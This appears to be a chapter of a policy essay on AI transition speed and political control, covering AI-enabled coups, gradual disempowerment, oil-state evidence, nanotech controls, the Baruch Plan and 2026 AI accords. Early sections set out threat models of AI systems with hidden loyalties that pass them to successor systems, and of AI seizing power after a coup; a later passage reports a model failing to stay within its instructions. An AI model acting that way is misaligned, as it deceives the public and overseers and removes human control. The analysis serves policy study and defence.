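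*AI-Enabled Coups* considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as planning, designing weapons and hacking, which is well beyond the systems of 2025. It estimates, with wide uncertainty, that one company might be able to run between a million and ten billion copies of such a system by 2030. A small group that controlled these copies might be able to seize a country without persuading many people to help.

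The simplest danger is that AI systems in the army or civil service obey one leader. Soldiers and officials can refuse an illegal order, delay it or tell a journalist about it. An AI system might do none of these things if its designers built it to put the president's orders before the law. This could happen without anyone planning a coup, because the president is often the lawful head of the armed forces and it may seem natural for military systems to obey him. A war or other crisis could also lead an army to adopt such systems before testing them properly.

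AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the public while working for someone else, most likely a senior executive of the company that made them. Davidson and colleagues think it would be very hard to arrange this today without other staff noticing. It would become easier if AI did the research and few humans looked at its work, and systems with a hidden loyalty could then pass it on to the systems they developed. Faster progress also makes inspection harder, because an auditor who needs six months to examine a system may finish after the developer has replaced it several times.

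The remaining danger is that a few people have access to much better AI than everyone else, even if no army has adopted it. Between finishing a model and releasing it, a company has a lead over the rest of its own country. Its advantage in capability is 2^(L/T), where L is the length of the delay and T is the time capability takes to double. If capability doubled every four months, a seven-month delay like GPT-4's would put insiders ahead of the public by a factor of a little over three. If it doubled every month, the factor would be 128, and legislators might not know that the gap existed.

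Each of these dangers can lead to another. A company executive with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to give other systems a hidden loyalty, and a president could ask such an AI how to get obedient systems into the army. The plotters are also at risk, because if they have misjudged their AI, it may seize power for itself after their coup succeeds.

### How coups succeed and fail

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power, provided the rest of the army didn't intervene.

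Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) draws on interviews with people who took part in coups in Ghana. Singh explains that most soldiers do not want to fight their comrades, so they try to join whichever side they expect the others to join. Plotters therefore succeed by convincing everyone that they have already won, and a radio station may be more useful to them than an arsenal. Generals succeed more often than junior officers, partly because they can more easily make success seem certain.

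This supports part of the AI argument. A group that controlled the AI systems on which officers relied for information might easily create a false impression that everyone else supported the coup. But such an impression can collapse. When four French generals seized Algiers in April 1961, President de Gaulle appealed to the nation in a broadcast that many conscripts heard on transistor radios. Large numbers of them refused to follow the generals, and the revolt was over within days, but such an appeal would not have worked on machines that obeyed only the generals.

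On the evening of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Less than three hours later, 190 of the assembly's 300 members had gathered inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn. The Constitutional Court, which removed him from office the following April, partly credited this outcome to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

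The Korean legislature could end martial law so quickly because the constitution already gave it that power and because soldiers were reluctant to stop it. An intelligence explosion lasting a few months would probably end before any army had replaced most of its soldiers with machines, so this protection would remain, although hackers might get around it. Over twenty years, an army would have plenty of time to replace its soldiers, so a slower transition would help citizens in this respect only if they used the time to decide whom the machines must obey.

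### Who could resist

Several companies develop advanced AI, so one that turned against the public would face others with similar systems. Davidson and colleagues accept that this competition makes the risk much lower, but doubt that it will last. Rising costs may drive companies out, the first to automate its research may leave the others behind, or a government may merge them into a single project. Competition also protects less well against an ambitious president than against an ambitious company executive, because a government can restrict several companies at once. In June 2026 the US government restricted new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI within about two weeks.

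Courts and legislatures could use AI too. With good enough systems, a small parliamentary staff could check thousands of government decisions for signs of abuse. But the staff would need models about as capable as the government's, and in a fast transition, getting them even a few months late could leave it far behind. Somebody would also have to act on what the staff found. A court can read a case faster with AI, but it still relies on officials or police to carry out its judgment.

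Davidson and colleagues want several safeguards in place before AI can give serious help to a coup:

- Developers train their systems to obey the law, and to refuse to help anyone bypass security or create hidden loyalties.
- Independent auditors look for such loyalties, with access to the models, the training data and preferably the code.
- Armed forces buy AI from several independent developers, and no one person can command enough autonomous weapons to seize power.
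- Developers tell employees, auditors and legislators from all the main parties what their internal models can do, and let several independent groups use them.

Having several AI suppliers resembles an old method of preventing coups, in which rulers keep separate armed forces that can block one another. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), the political scientist Erica De Bruin found that this method makes coups less likely to succeed. But creating a new force can provoke the existing army to attempt a coup, and the fighting may then grow into a civil war. Adding a rival AI system could carry a similar risk because the officers commanding the existing systems would have careers to protect, even though the systems themselves would not.

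Davidson and colleagues also advise against putting all advanced AI into one government project unless that is needed to reduce other dangers. A single project could better protect its models from foreign spies and would have less reason to race against domestic rivals. But there might be nobody outside it who understands its systems well enough to inspect them. If a government creates one anyway, the researchers want courts, legislative committees and preferably allied countries to oversee it.

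The rule that AI must obey the law is hard to apply. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a legislature may each claim that the law is on their side. If AI systems always accept a particular court's decision, that court could take power. If they interpret the law for themselves, a clever lawyer might persuade them with a loophole that no human soldier would take seriously. Davidson and colleagues have no complete solution, but they recommend testing the systems on a very large number of difficult cases before anyone relies on them.

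They have more hope for contracts, because a government that buys AI cannot change the seller's terms on its own. The Pentagon dispute was an early test. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, both of which would help a ruler depend on fewer people. The appeals court upheld the Pentagon's power to exclude Claude. It did not doubt the company's good intentions, but it accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. Elected governments have a fair argument that a private company should not decide what their armed forces may do. But if the government can buy from a competitor with weaker terms, a contract will restrain it only when all the leading developers insist on similar limits or the legislature writes those limits into law.

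## How governments can lose control in a slow transition

A coup requires someone who wants power, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose control of their society over several decades without anyone trying to take it from them. Kulveit and his colleagues expect this to happen as AI gradually takes over the work that governments and companies now need people to do. If they are right, slow adoption of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor expect would not prevent the loss of control but only spread it over more years.

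### Why institutions respond to people

Kulveit and his co-authors give two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well, though far from perfectly. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. These institutions also depend on human work, so they have to keep people fairly healthy, educated and cooperative even without such pressure. The researchers think this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

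In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60 percent of national output for more than a century. Companies sell coffee because people who earn wages can buy it. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages, and with them their influence over what companies make. Earlier machines took over single tasks such as weaving, and workers moved to other tasks, but AI might do those too. An employer who wanted to keep people in charge would struggle against competitors whose AI decided faster and cost less. Young people would also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would make replacing workers with AI even more attractive.

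The argument about culture is more speculative. Harmful beliefs have always spread, but those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss things with one another could keep spreading such a belief even after it has ruined its human followers.

Kulveit and his co-authors share Drexler's worry about rulers who do not need people, but they think it applies even when the rulers are decent. They build on the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that states gave people more say in government because they depended on them.

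In the paper's milder outcome, people are richer than ever but decide less and less of what happens, which would be enough to end political control. In its worst outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford food.

### A government that stops living on wages

A hypothetical country has a yearly income of 100, of which 60 is wages and 40 is company profits. The government taxes both at 30 percent. AI then spreads slowly over thirty years. The economy doubles, growing only 2.3 percent a year, but wages fall from 60 to 20.

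| | At the start | Thirty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Company profits | 40 | 180 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 60 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 60 percent | 10 percent |
| Extra revenue if wages rise by a tenth | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Extra revenue if profits rise by a tenth | 1.2 | 5.4 |

Suppose a training scheme costs 1 a year and raises wages by a tenth. It more than pays for itself at the start but loses money thirty years later. A finance minister who only wanted to balance the budget would then close it and help AI companies build data centres.

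The government can pay workers' households an allowance of 30 and still have 30 left for everything else, as much as before. Their after-tax income rises slightly, from 42 to 44, with 14 now coming from wages and 30 from the allowance. But they get two thirds of their income from a government that gets only a tenth of its revenue from their wages. Refusing to work therefore gives them little leverage over the government, which can put heavy pressure on them by threatening to cut the allowance. Elections continue throughout, and most voters may have supported every step.

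These numbers are invented, and wages might never fall like this. If they do, thirty years of moderate growth is enough to reverse who depends on whom.

### How one loss leads to another

People often reply that one institution can make up for the weakness of another, as Kulveit describes in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*. When he says that people may lose their economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute the money. When he says that the state may stop caring about people, they answer that democratic culture will prevent it. He finds each answer reasonable alone but thinks they fail together, because the state and the culture would become less dependent on people at the same time. The allowance in the example solves the economic problem by making people rely entirely on the state's goodwill.

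Losses in one area can also cause losses in another. In the example, companies end up providing 90 percent of the government's revenue, so ministers would listen to them carefully. Tobacco companies used their money for decades to influence laws and public attitudes, and many of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that invest heavily in AI. If such companies persuaded voters that AI should make most decisions, ministers would have even less reason to limit it, and the companies would have more money to spend on persuasion.

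A government could require companies to keep people in important jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because the more income a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. If only some countries adopted these rules, the strongest economies might be in the countries where citizens had the least power.

### Evidence from oil states

No government has funded itself mainly from AI profits yet, but several do so from oil. Many political scientists think that having a lot of oil makes a dictatorship less likely to become a democracy, which they consider part of the "resource curse".

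In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo disputed the claim that oil wealth makes countries less democratic. Most earlier studies compared countries with one another over a few decades, but oil producers may differ from other countries in ways that have nothing to do with oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore collected figures going back to 1800 and asked whether countries became less democratic as their own oil income rose. Their main model covers 163 countries and allows for lasting differences between them and for worldwide changes from year to year. They found no such effect, and some of their results suggested the opposite. They also examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in eight of these countries and rise in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern.

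Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They pointed out that no country produced much oil before 1918, and that foreign companies kept most of the profits from developing countries until the 1970s. Governments then took over the oil fields. By one estimate, their share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. When they allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980, Andersen and Ross found that oil held back democracy after that point. Countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 those without it did so more than twice as often.

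They also criticised the study of 53 countries for having no comparison group. Oil producers did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries changed much more.

The effect is modest. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, about $2,600 more oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the effect begins in 1980, and by almost 5 points if it begins in 1984. The estimate deserves some caution because it depends so much on the starting date. Andersen and Ross also say they cannot prove that the government takeovers caused the change.

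If this explanation is right, oil began to protect dictators only when governments collected the money themselves. Having the state take most of the profits from AI could therefore give it the same independence from its citizens. Leaving the profits with the companies would avoid this, but would give their owners more power.

The study is mainly about dictatorships that stay dictatorships. Andersen and Ross report that other researchers have found no average effect of oil on countries that are already democracies. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names Botswana and Norway as resource-rich countries that have done well. In 2024, Botswana's voters removed the party that had governed since independence in 1966. This is encouraging, because most of the leading AI companies are in a long-established democracy. But oil states still need soldiers, police and officials, so we can't learn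 from them what would happen if AI replaced those people too.

### Can ownership replace wages?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that even if people no longer earned wages, they would still own the companies and machines, so they would receive the profits. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than half. To keep people from depending on a yearly allowance, he also suggests that the government give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns.

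In the example country, replacing the allowance of 30 would take investments worth 600 earning 5 percent a year. That is three years of national income. If the government started immediately and reinvested the returns, it could save this amount by setting aside about 9 a year for thirty years. This contribution would be 30 percent of its revenue at the start and 15 percent at the end, which is a lot but not impossible.

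Ownership has weaknesses that wages do not. Someone who loses their savings today can still get a job, but someone who lives entirely on investments depends on the state to protect them. Old wealth also loses influence when new industries grow quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners had a strong position before the Industrial Revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. A public fund might avoid this if it could buy shares in every important new company, though the founders may not want to sell.

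Davidson also doubts that every human would lose power. He thinks the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would notice the danger and agree to stop it. If developers can make AI do what they intend, he guesses that a small group taking nearly all power is about ten times as likely as all humans losing it. But he finds it plausible that ordinary competition could leave a few owners and officials in charge and everyone else powerless. He and Kulveit hardly disagree about this, and it is what matters for citizens, because a democracy has lost political control even if a few people still hold power.

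### Can voters act in time?

Davidson's other main objection is that people can deal with gradual problems as they appear, when they will understand the problems much better and have powerful AI to help. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) similarly criticises Kulveit and his co-authors for describing only pressures that make matters worse, as if people would not resist their own decline.

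Jedlička's historical examples of resistance include the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on its use. He expects more resistance of this kind because AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

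This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. But the writers won because the studios still needed them. The Luddites lost after the British government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and made breaking machines punishable by death. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make protests even easier to predict and suppress. Strikes and protests would therefore work best in the early years, when people have lost the least and may see little reason to join them.

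Davidson hopes that truthful AI advisers would warn people about what was happening. According to *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, even a loyal AI for every citizen would help only a little, because companies and states also pursue their own aims.

Past industrial change also seems to favour the critics, though Tilly's explanation weakens the comparison. Machines took over a great deal of work in nineteenth-century Britain, yet more people gained the vote. A reform in 1867 roughly doubled the electorate of England and Wales, to about two million men. Another in 1918 raised the British electorate from about 8 million to 21 million and included many women for the first time. But industrial states needed educated workers and willing soldiers, and Britain had just conscripted millions of men when it passed the 1918 reform. If people gained political rights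 partly because states needed them more, the British case is weak evidence about a technology that reduces that need.

However, people have often kept rights after the original reason for them disappeared. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960, and nobody lost the vote as a result. Voters may be able to keep a right they could no longer win, at least while officials and soldiers still obey election results.

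### What extra time gives and what it costs

In a 2014 note, the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord asked which speed of AI takeoff would be better. They argued for a slow one, lasting years or decades, and gave three advantages:

- Safety researchers would know what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable.
- Many more people would take the danger seriously, perhaps as many as now worry about climate change. This could produce hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before.
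- Competitors would have time to catch up, and companies would probably license their systems to others. Power would stay closer to its present distribution, and a fault in a single AI system would be less likely to ruin everything.

They valued slowness so highly that they considered favouring AI modelled on the human brain. Such an AI would be harder to understand and control, but it might improve itself more slowly for the same reason. According to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, OpenAI's strategy also assumed that a slow takeoff was safer, provided it began soon.

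Cotton-Barratt and Ord were unsure whether having many powerful actors would be good overall. One cost is that more groups would have access to dangerous abilities, and for longer. Suppose every group with access has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster. If three groups have access for one year, the total risk is about 3 percent. If twenty groups have it for twenty years, the risk is about 98 percent. To bring that back down to 3 percent, each group would have to become about 130 times safer. Hundreds of times more safety work might achieve this, but nobody knows how much safety each extra year of work would buy. (The fast case also looks better than it is, because the calculation ignores what the winner might do afterwards.)

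A slow transition also prolongs competition. A company far ahead of its rivals can keep people in charge of important decisions without falling behind, but if twenty companies stay close together for twenty years, each will repeatedly have to choose between human oversight and keeping up. When Davidson tried to write the most convincing version of Kulveit's argument, he imagined about twenty leading companies and several rival blocs of countries, because so many groups would struggle to agree. The even spread of power that protects people from a single dictator could therefore make a gradual loss of control harder to stop.

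### Temporary arrangements that stay

Britain's prime minister Robert Peel brought back income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure for three years. The tax still officially expires every April, but Parliament keeps renewing it because the government can't do without the money.

A slow transition gives people time to get used to arrangements they accepted only for an emergency. An agency might let an AI system decide benefit claims for two years to clear a backlog. Some experienced staff retire, and managers see no need to train replacements. After fifteen years, nobody at the agency can decide a difficult claim without the system, so officials renew it whether or not it works well. Collingridge described the same difficulty in changing established technologies, but here the public institution itself has become hard to change.

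Jedlička expects early decisions about AI to have similar lasting effects and compares them with the choice of railway track width. In 1846 Parliament made the narrower of two rival widths the standard for new lines in Great Britain. The Great Western Railway, whose wider track allowed faster trains, did not finish converting its track until 1892. Jedlička suggests that today's choices about how to train AI, and whose instructions it follows, may carry over into later systems.

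A government can keep control of an arrangement even if it is permanent. Members of Parliament can still calculate how much income tax raises, debate the tax and vote to end it. They would have much less control over an AI system if they had to use that same system to find out whether it was working and what would happen if they switched it off.

### What a slower transition changes

A slower transition helps most with dangers that come from having no time to respond. Legislators can pass a law before a developer is strong enough to ignore it, and rivals can start their own projects before one leader overtakes them all. A government that discovers a foreign project can negotiate before it has to decide whether to attack.

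People can lose their economic leverage even in a slow transition. A government that gets only a tenth of its revenue from taxes on wages has little need for workers, whether the change took three years or thirty. A slow transition may also make some dangers worse, because armies and agencies have longer to replace their people with AI, and more groups have time to obtain dangerous systems.

Whether citizens gain from the extra years depends on how early they use them. In the example country, the government could replace the allowance with a public fund by saving about 9 a year if it began immediately. If it waited twenty years, it would have to save almost 48 a year to finish on time, which is about all the tax it would then collect.

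## Ways to slow the change or speed the response

Governments that fear a fast transition can try to slow it down, or they can prepare to respond faster. Readers can compare the proposals by asking how much time each would gain, who would have to agree to it, how anyone would detect cheating, and who would control the people or machines that enforce it.

### Drexler's advice to the leader

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler also advised the "leading force" on how to use its advantage, assuming it meant well. He expected dangerous replicators to be far easier to design than defences against them, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. Even a careful leader would therefore have dangerous replicators before it had defences, and would have to contain them in the meantime.

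Designers could build limits into each assembler. It might stop copying itself after a fixed number of copies, need an artificial "vitamin" found only in the laboratory, or make only a few kinds of product. Researchers could do riskier work in a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb, where a computer moves an assembler arm inside a tiny chamber. Any attempt to break in would disturb sensors around the chamber and set off a tiny charge that burned everything inside. Researchers could get results out of this laboratory without letting any machines out. The leader could also destroy its records of how it made the first general-purpose assemblers, and release only limited assemblers to the public.

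The leader could begin all this immediately, because nobody else has to agree. But Drexler saw secrecy and limited assemblers only as delaying tactics, since other groups would eventually make general-purpose assemblers. Destroying the records would only deny rivals the time they could have saved by spying, which Burr estimated at a year or two for the Soviet bomb. Outsiders also could not check whether the leader was following its own rules.

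Drexler rejected two more drastic policies. He argued that a democracy that suppressed its own research would leave the lead to somebody less scrupulous. Like Reynolds, he doubted that a worldwide ban would work. Enforcing one by conquest would mean attacking nuclear powers, which might cause the catastrophe the ban was meant to prevent.

He wanted the leader to use the extra time to build active shields, which are automatic defences that find and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. The machines in a shield should be unable to do anything else, and independent teams should design parallel versions so that one hidden mistake could not disable them all. A working shield would make the speed of change matter less, because it could respond in minutes without waiting for a legislature.

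A shield would be hard to deploy because it has to operate wherever somebody might release a replicator, including in other countries. Their governments would have to believe that the foreign machines in their soil and air could be used only for defense. Drexler hoped that rival countries might develop shields together, so that each could inspect the design. But that would take a treaty, and the leading country might have only a year or two to negotiate it.

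### Who should control the nanofactories

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wanted controls in place before the first nanofactory existed. Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, proposed a fairly large, self-contained factory under central control, for use worldwide. A tabletop factory can't blow away on the wind, and whoever controls it can decide what it makes. That October, the Center's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) argued that a special administrative system would take so long to create that work on it should begin before the technology arrived.

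In *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology* (2002), Phoenix had already considered how such a body should behave. He pointed out that people expect different things of merchants, police officers and librarians. Guarding against loss may require force and even deception, but a merchant should be honest and a librarian should share information. An administration that kept weapons out of the wrong hands, sold factories and published useful designs would need all three codes of conduct. It would also need to stop the guards from running everything, which is the hardest part.

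A single international administration could gain years if it removed the reason to race, but nearly every country able to build a nanofactory would have to join. Even small-scale cheating would be dangerous. The Kurzweil Library lists a black market in nanofactories among the risks Phoenix foresaw. If nanofactories doubled as fast as his design allows, inspectors would have to find the first uncontrolled one within days.

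In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud conceded that nobody could verify a complete ban on weapons made with assemblers. As a promise that would be easier to check, he proposed that countries agree not to build such weapons in enormous numbers or prepare the facilities to do so. Each country would let its treaty partners keep monitoring equipment on its territory. If one cheated, the others would have as long to respond as the cheater needed to prepare a build-up, but very little time once the build-up had started.

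Countries might expel the monitors in a serious crisis, so Gubrud wanted the system in place before any confrontation. He saw that this would be politically difficult, because arms control is supported mainly by people who fear war, and they fear it least in the calm years when a treaty would be easiest to get. He suggested starting with a ban on weapons in orbit and an agreement on who owns resources in space and under the sea, before those resources become worth fighting over.

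He thought that, in the long run, only an integrated international security system, which he called "in effect a single global regime", could prevent a war between countries with assemblers. He knew that a world government could turn into a tyranny, and hoped that countries could agree on common laws while keeping their own customs and local laws. He did not explain how the regime could overpower a great power that broke the rules without also being able to overpower everyone else.

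Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann want to avoid a single regime. Their Foresight Institute chapter, *Defend Against Physical Threats*, proposes dividing Drexler's active shields among many owners who do not trust one another. Each part of the shield would watch the other parts as well as the public. If one part attacked somebody without cause, the rest would combine to stop it.

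Detecting tiny weapons would require sensors almost everywhere, even in people's homes. To protect privacy, the sensors would work like a sniffer dog, which reacts to explosives but reveals nothing else about a suitcase. Computers can already search some kinds of encrypted data without decrypting them, and a system might be able to prove that it had followed its rules without showing anyone the data. The three writers admit that this would be difficult to police, because the others can see a watcher attack its neighbour with a drone but might never know if it secretly reads private data.

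William Binney, a senior official at America's National Security Agency, developed a surveillance program called ThinThread that kept data on individuals encrypted unless a judge found good reason to suspect them of a serious crime. The agency cancelled it and later used a system without those protections. This precedent is discouraging because an organisation that can build surveillance with such protections can usually build it without them.

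Starting the system would also be dangerous, because if one country installed its shield first, others might fear that it was about to disarm them, and attack. The writers want everyone to switch on their shields at the same time, but admit that they "have no simple answer" to this danger. So even their decentralised system would have to begin with a bargain between the strongest military powers, who would have the most to lose from it.

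### The Baruch Plan

Governments once tried to put a new technology under international control while only one country had it. In March 1946 an American committee published the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which concluded that inspections alone would not prevent countries from building atomic bombs. A uranium plant can serve peaceful or military purposes, so inspectors would have to guess its owner's intentions. The report proposed that an international authority own the uranium and run every dangerous plant. Inspectors who found such a plant run by anyone else would then know immediately that its owner was cheating.

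Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. The authority he proposed would own or manage all nuclear activities that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Any country that broke the rules would be punished, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to protect themselves or their allies. Once the system was fully working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and hand over what it knew about making them.

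Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

Either order would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have had to destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building some. Neither government could be sure the other would complete the exchange, and Fearon's gunslingers have the same problem.

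The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote meant little because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. The talks continued without success until after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949.

Other obstacles may have mattered more than the order of the steps. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he probably wanted one whatever the treaty said. The Soviet government also disliked letting foreigners inspect its country and distrusted an authority in which America's allies would have had a majority. The United States exploded two more atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks, which probably made agreement harder.

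The plan dealt well with cheating but poorly with the question of who would control the controlling authority. It also shows why negotiators prefer to exchange concessions in small steps. Suppose each step leaves one country exposed for a month. If the other side's forces double every four months, they can grow by about 19 percent during that month, and a government might accept the risk. If they double every 15 hours, they can triple during a step that lasts only one day. Countries that want to disarm gradually therefore have to finish before the fast growth begins.

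### Promises with triggers

Governments and companies may find it easier to agree on what they would do later than on what to do now. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), the AI policy researcher Holden Karnofsky describes promises of the form "if an AI system can do X, we will do Y". For example, if a model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, its developer would not release it without strong protections against misuse and theft.

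Such a promise requires little of its signatories if the danger never arises, so sceptics can sign it too. It also avoids the problem with Treder's forecasts, because nobody has to predict the year the danger will come. The signatories do most of their arguing before anyone knows which company will have to stop.

The faster capability grows, the lower the trigger for a response must be, because capability keeps growing until the response takes effect. If the response takes a year and capability doubles every four months, the trigger must be set at one-eighth of the dangerous level. If capability doubles every month, the trigger must be set at 1/4,096 of that level, where it would stop a great many harmless systems and companies would be tempted to ignore it. Preparing the response in advance would reduce this problem by shortening the delay, as American air traffic controllers had unknowingly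 done before September 2001.

A company that has promised to pause also has a reason to change its mind as the trigger gets close. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped this promise and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is reasonable from the company's point of view, since pausing alone may just let a competitor take the lead. A trigger therefore needs either several signatories or a law that enforces it.

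OpenAI's triggers led to action, but not to a lasting stop. On 1 September it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level for hacking ability in its safety rules. It limited the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers and began releasing a restricted version two days later. OpenAI itself decided both that the model had reached the level and what response was enough.

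### The proposals of 2026

None of the main proposals that AI companies and governments adopted after the summer of 2026 legally obliges anyone to slow down:

| | Who has agreed | What they have agreed to do | How others could detect cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | Each company alone | Stop some kinds of training until it is satisfied | Mostly from what the company discloses |
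| **Embedded evaluators** | Anthropic and OpenAI | Let outside experts work inside the company | The evaluators could see it |
| **White House accord** | Six American companies | Set up controls, audits and a board committee | Through auditors that the companies hire |
| **US–China dialogue** | The two governments | Talk, and warn each other of serious incidents | Neither has announced inspections |

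A company gains little time by pausing alone. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI describes suspending part of its training for two weeks in August and keeping its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. A longer pause would not necessarily help much more, because the leader can delay the world's most advanced AI at most until the runner-up catches up.

The Associated Press reported that in September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its instructions in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. These pauses must have cost OpenAI money, so they are better evidence of good intentions than signing a letter. But the company can resume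 without anyone else's approval.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed going beyond separate pauses in his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He suggested first embedding independent evaluators in AI companies, then coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and finally cooperating worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Within days, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though his company had delayed a model over safety concerns.

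Evaluators could warn governments about capabilities that a company has not released, which are the largest gap in what outsiders can see. This would not by itself slow the change. Evaluators would also add little to political control if they reported only to the company's managers or if those managers could dismiss them.

The second step is much harder, because competitors who agree to produce less usually break competition law. The American government has not encouraged such agreements. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warned companies against using safety arguments to win rules that keep competitors out, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

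President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes one page of voluntary promises. The companies will monitor their models during training and use, partly to prevent them from breaking into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor will check the monitoring, and independent board members will read the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

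Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no means of enforcement. In September the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The deadlines set when officials met the companies again on 3 December were still voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, adopt minimum standards by 31 January 2027, and "aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date.

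January is four months after the signing, which is quick compared with most laws and is about one doubling at AI's recent pace. The audits could uncover dangerous carelessness, but they do not cap the size or speed of any project, and each company chooses its own auditor. The accord may have a little more force than it seems to, because the FTC has often punished companies for breaking public promises about privacy and might treat a broken safety promise the same way. It was already investigating several AI companies for possible deception.

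### Washington and Beijing

An accord among American companies does not slow Chinese ones. In September the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

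The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails, but does not specify them. The day after the summit, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

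A rule that humans must take part is easy to accept but hard to check, since an officer given ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets would technically satisfy it. An incident channel between governments is more modest but probably more useful. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. If an AI agent attacked a Chinese power station by mistake, an American official could use such a channel to tell Beijing it was a mistake before Beijing decided how to respond.

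The United States is also trying to keep China behind. Three days before the summit, it restricted remote access to advanced chips, a move China opposed. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who think such curbs could strain relations further. The two policies are consistent only if Washington wants a longer lead so it can use the extra time to work on safety, and China has no way to verify that this is the aim.

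### Drexler's case for coercive cooperation

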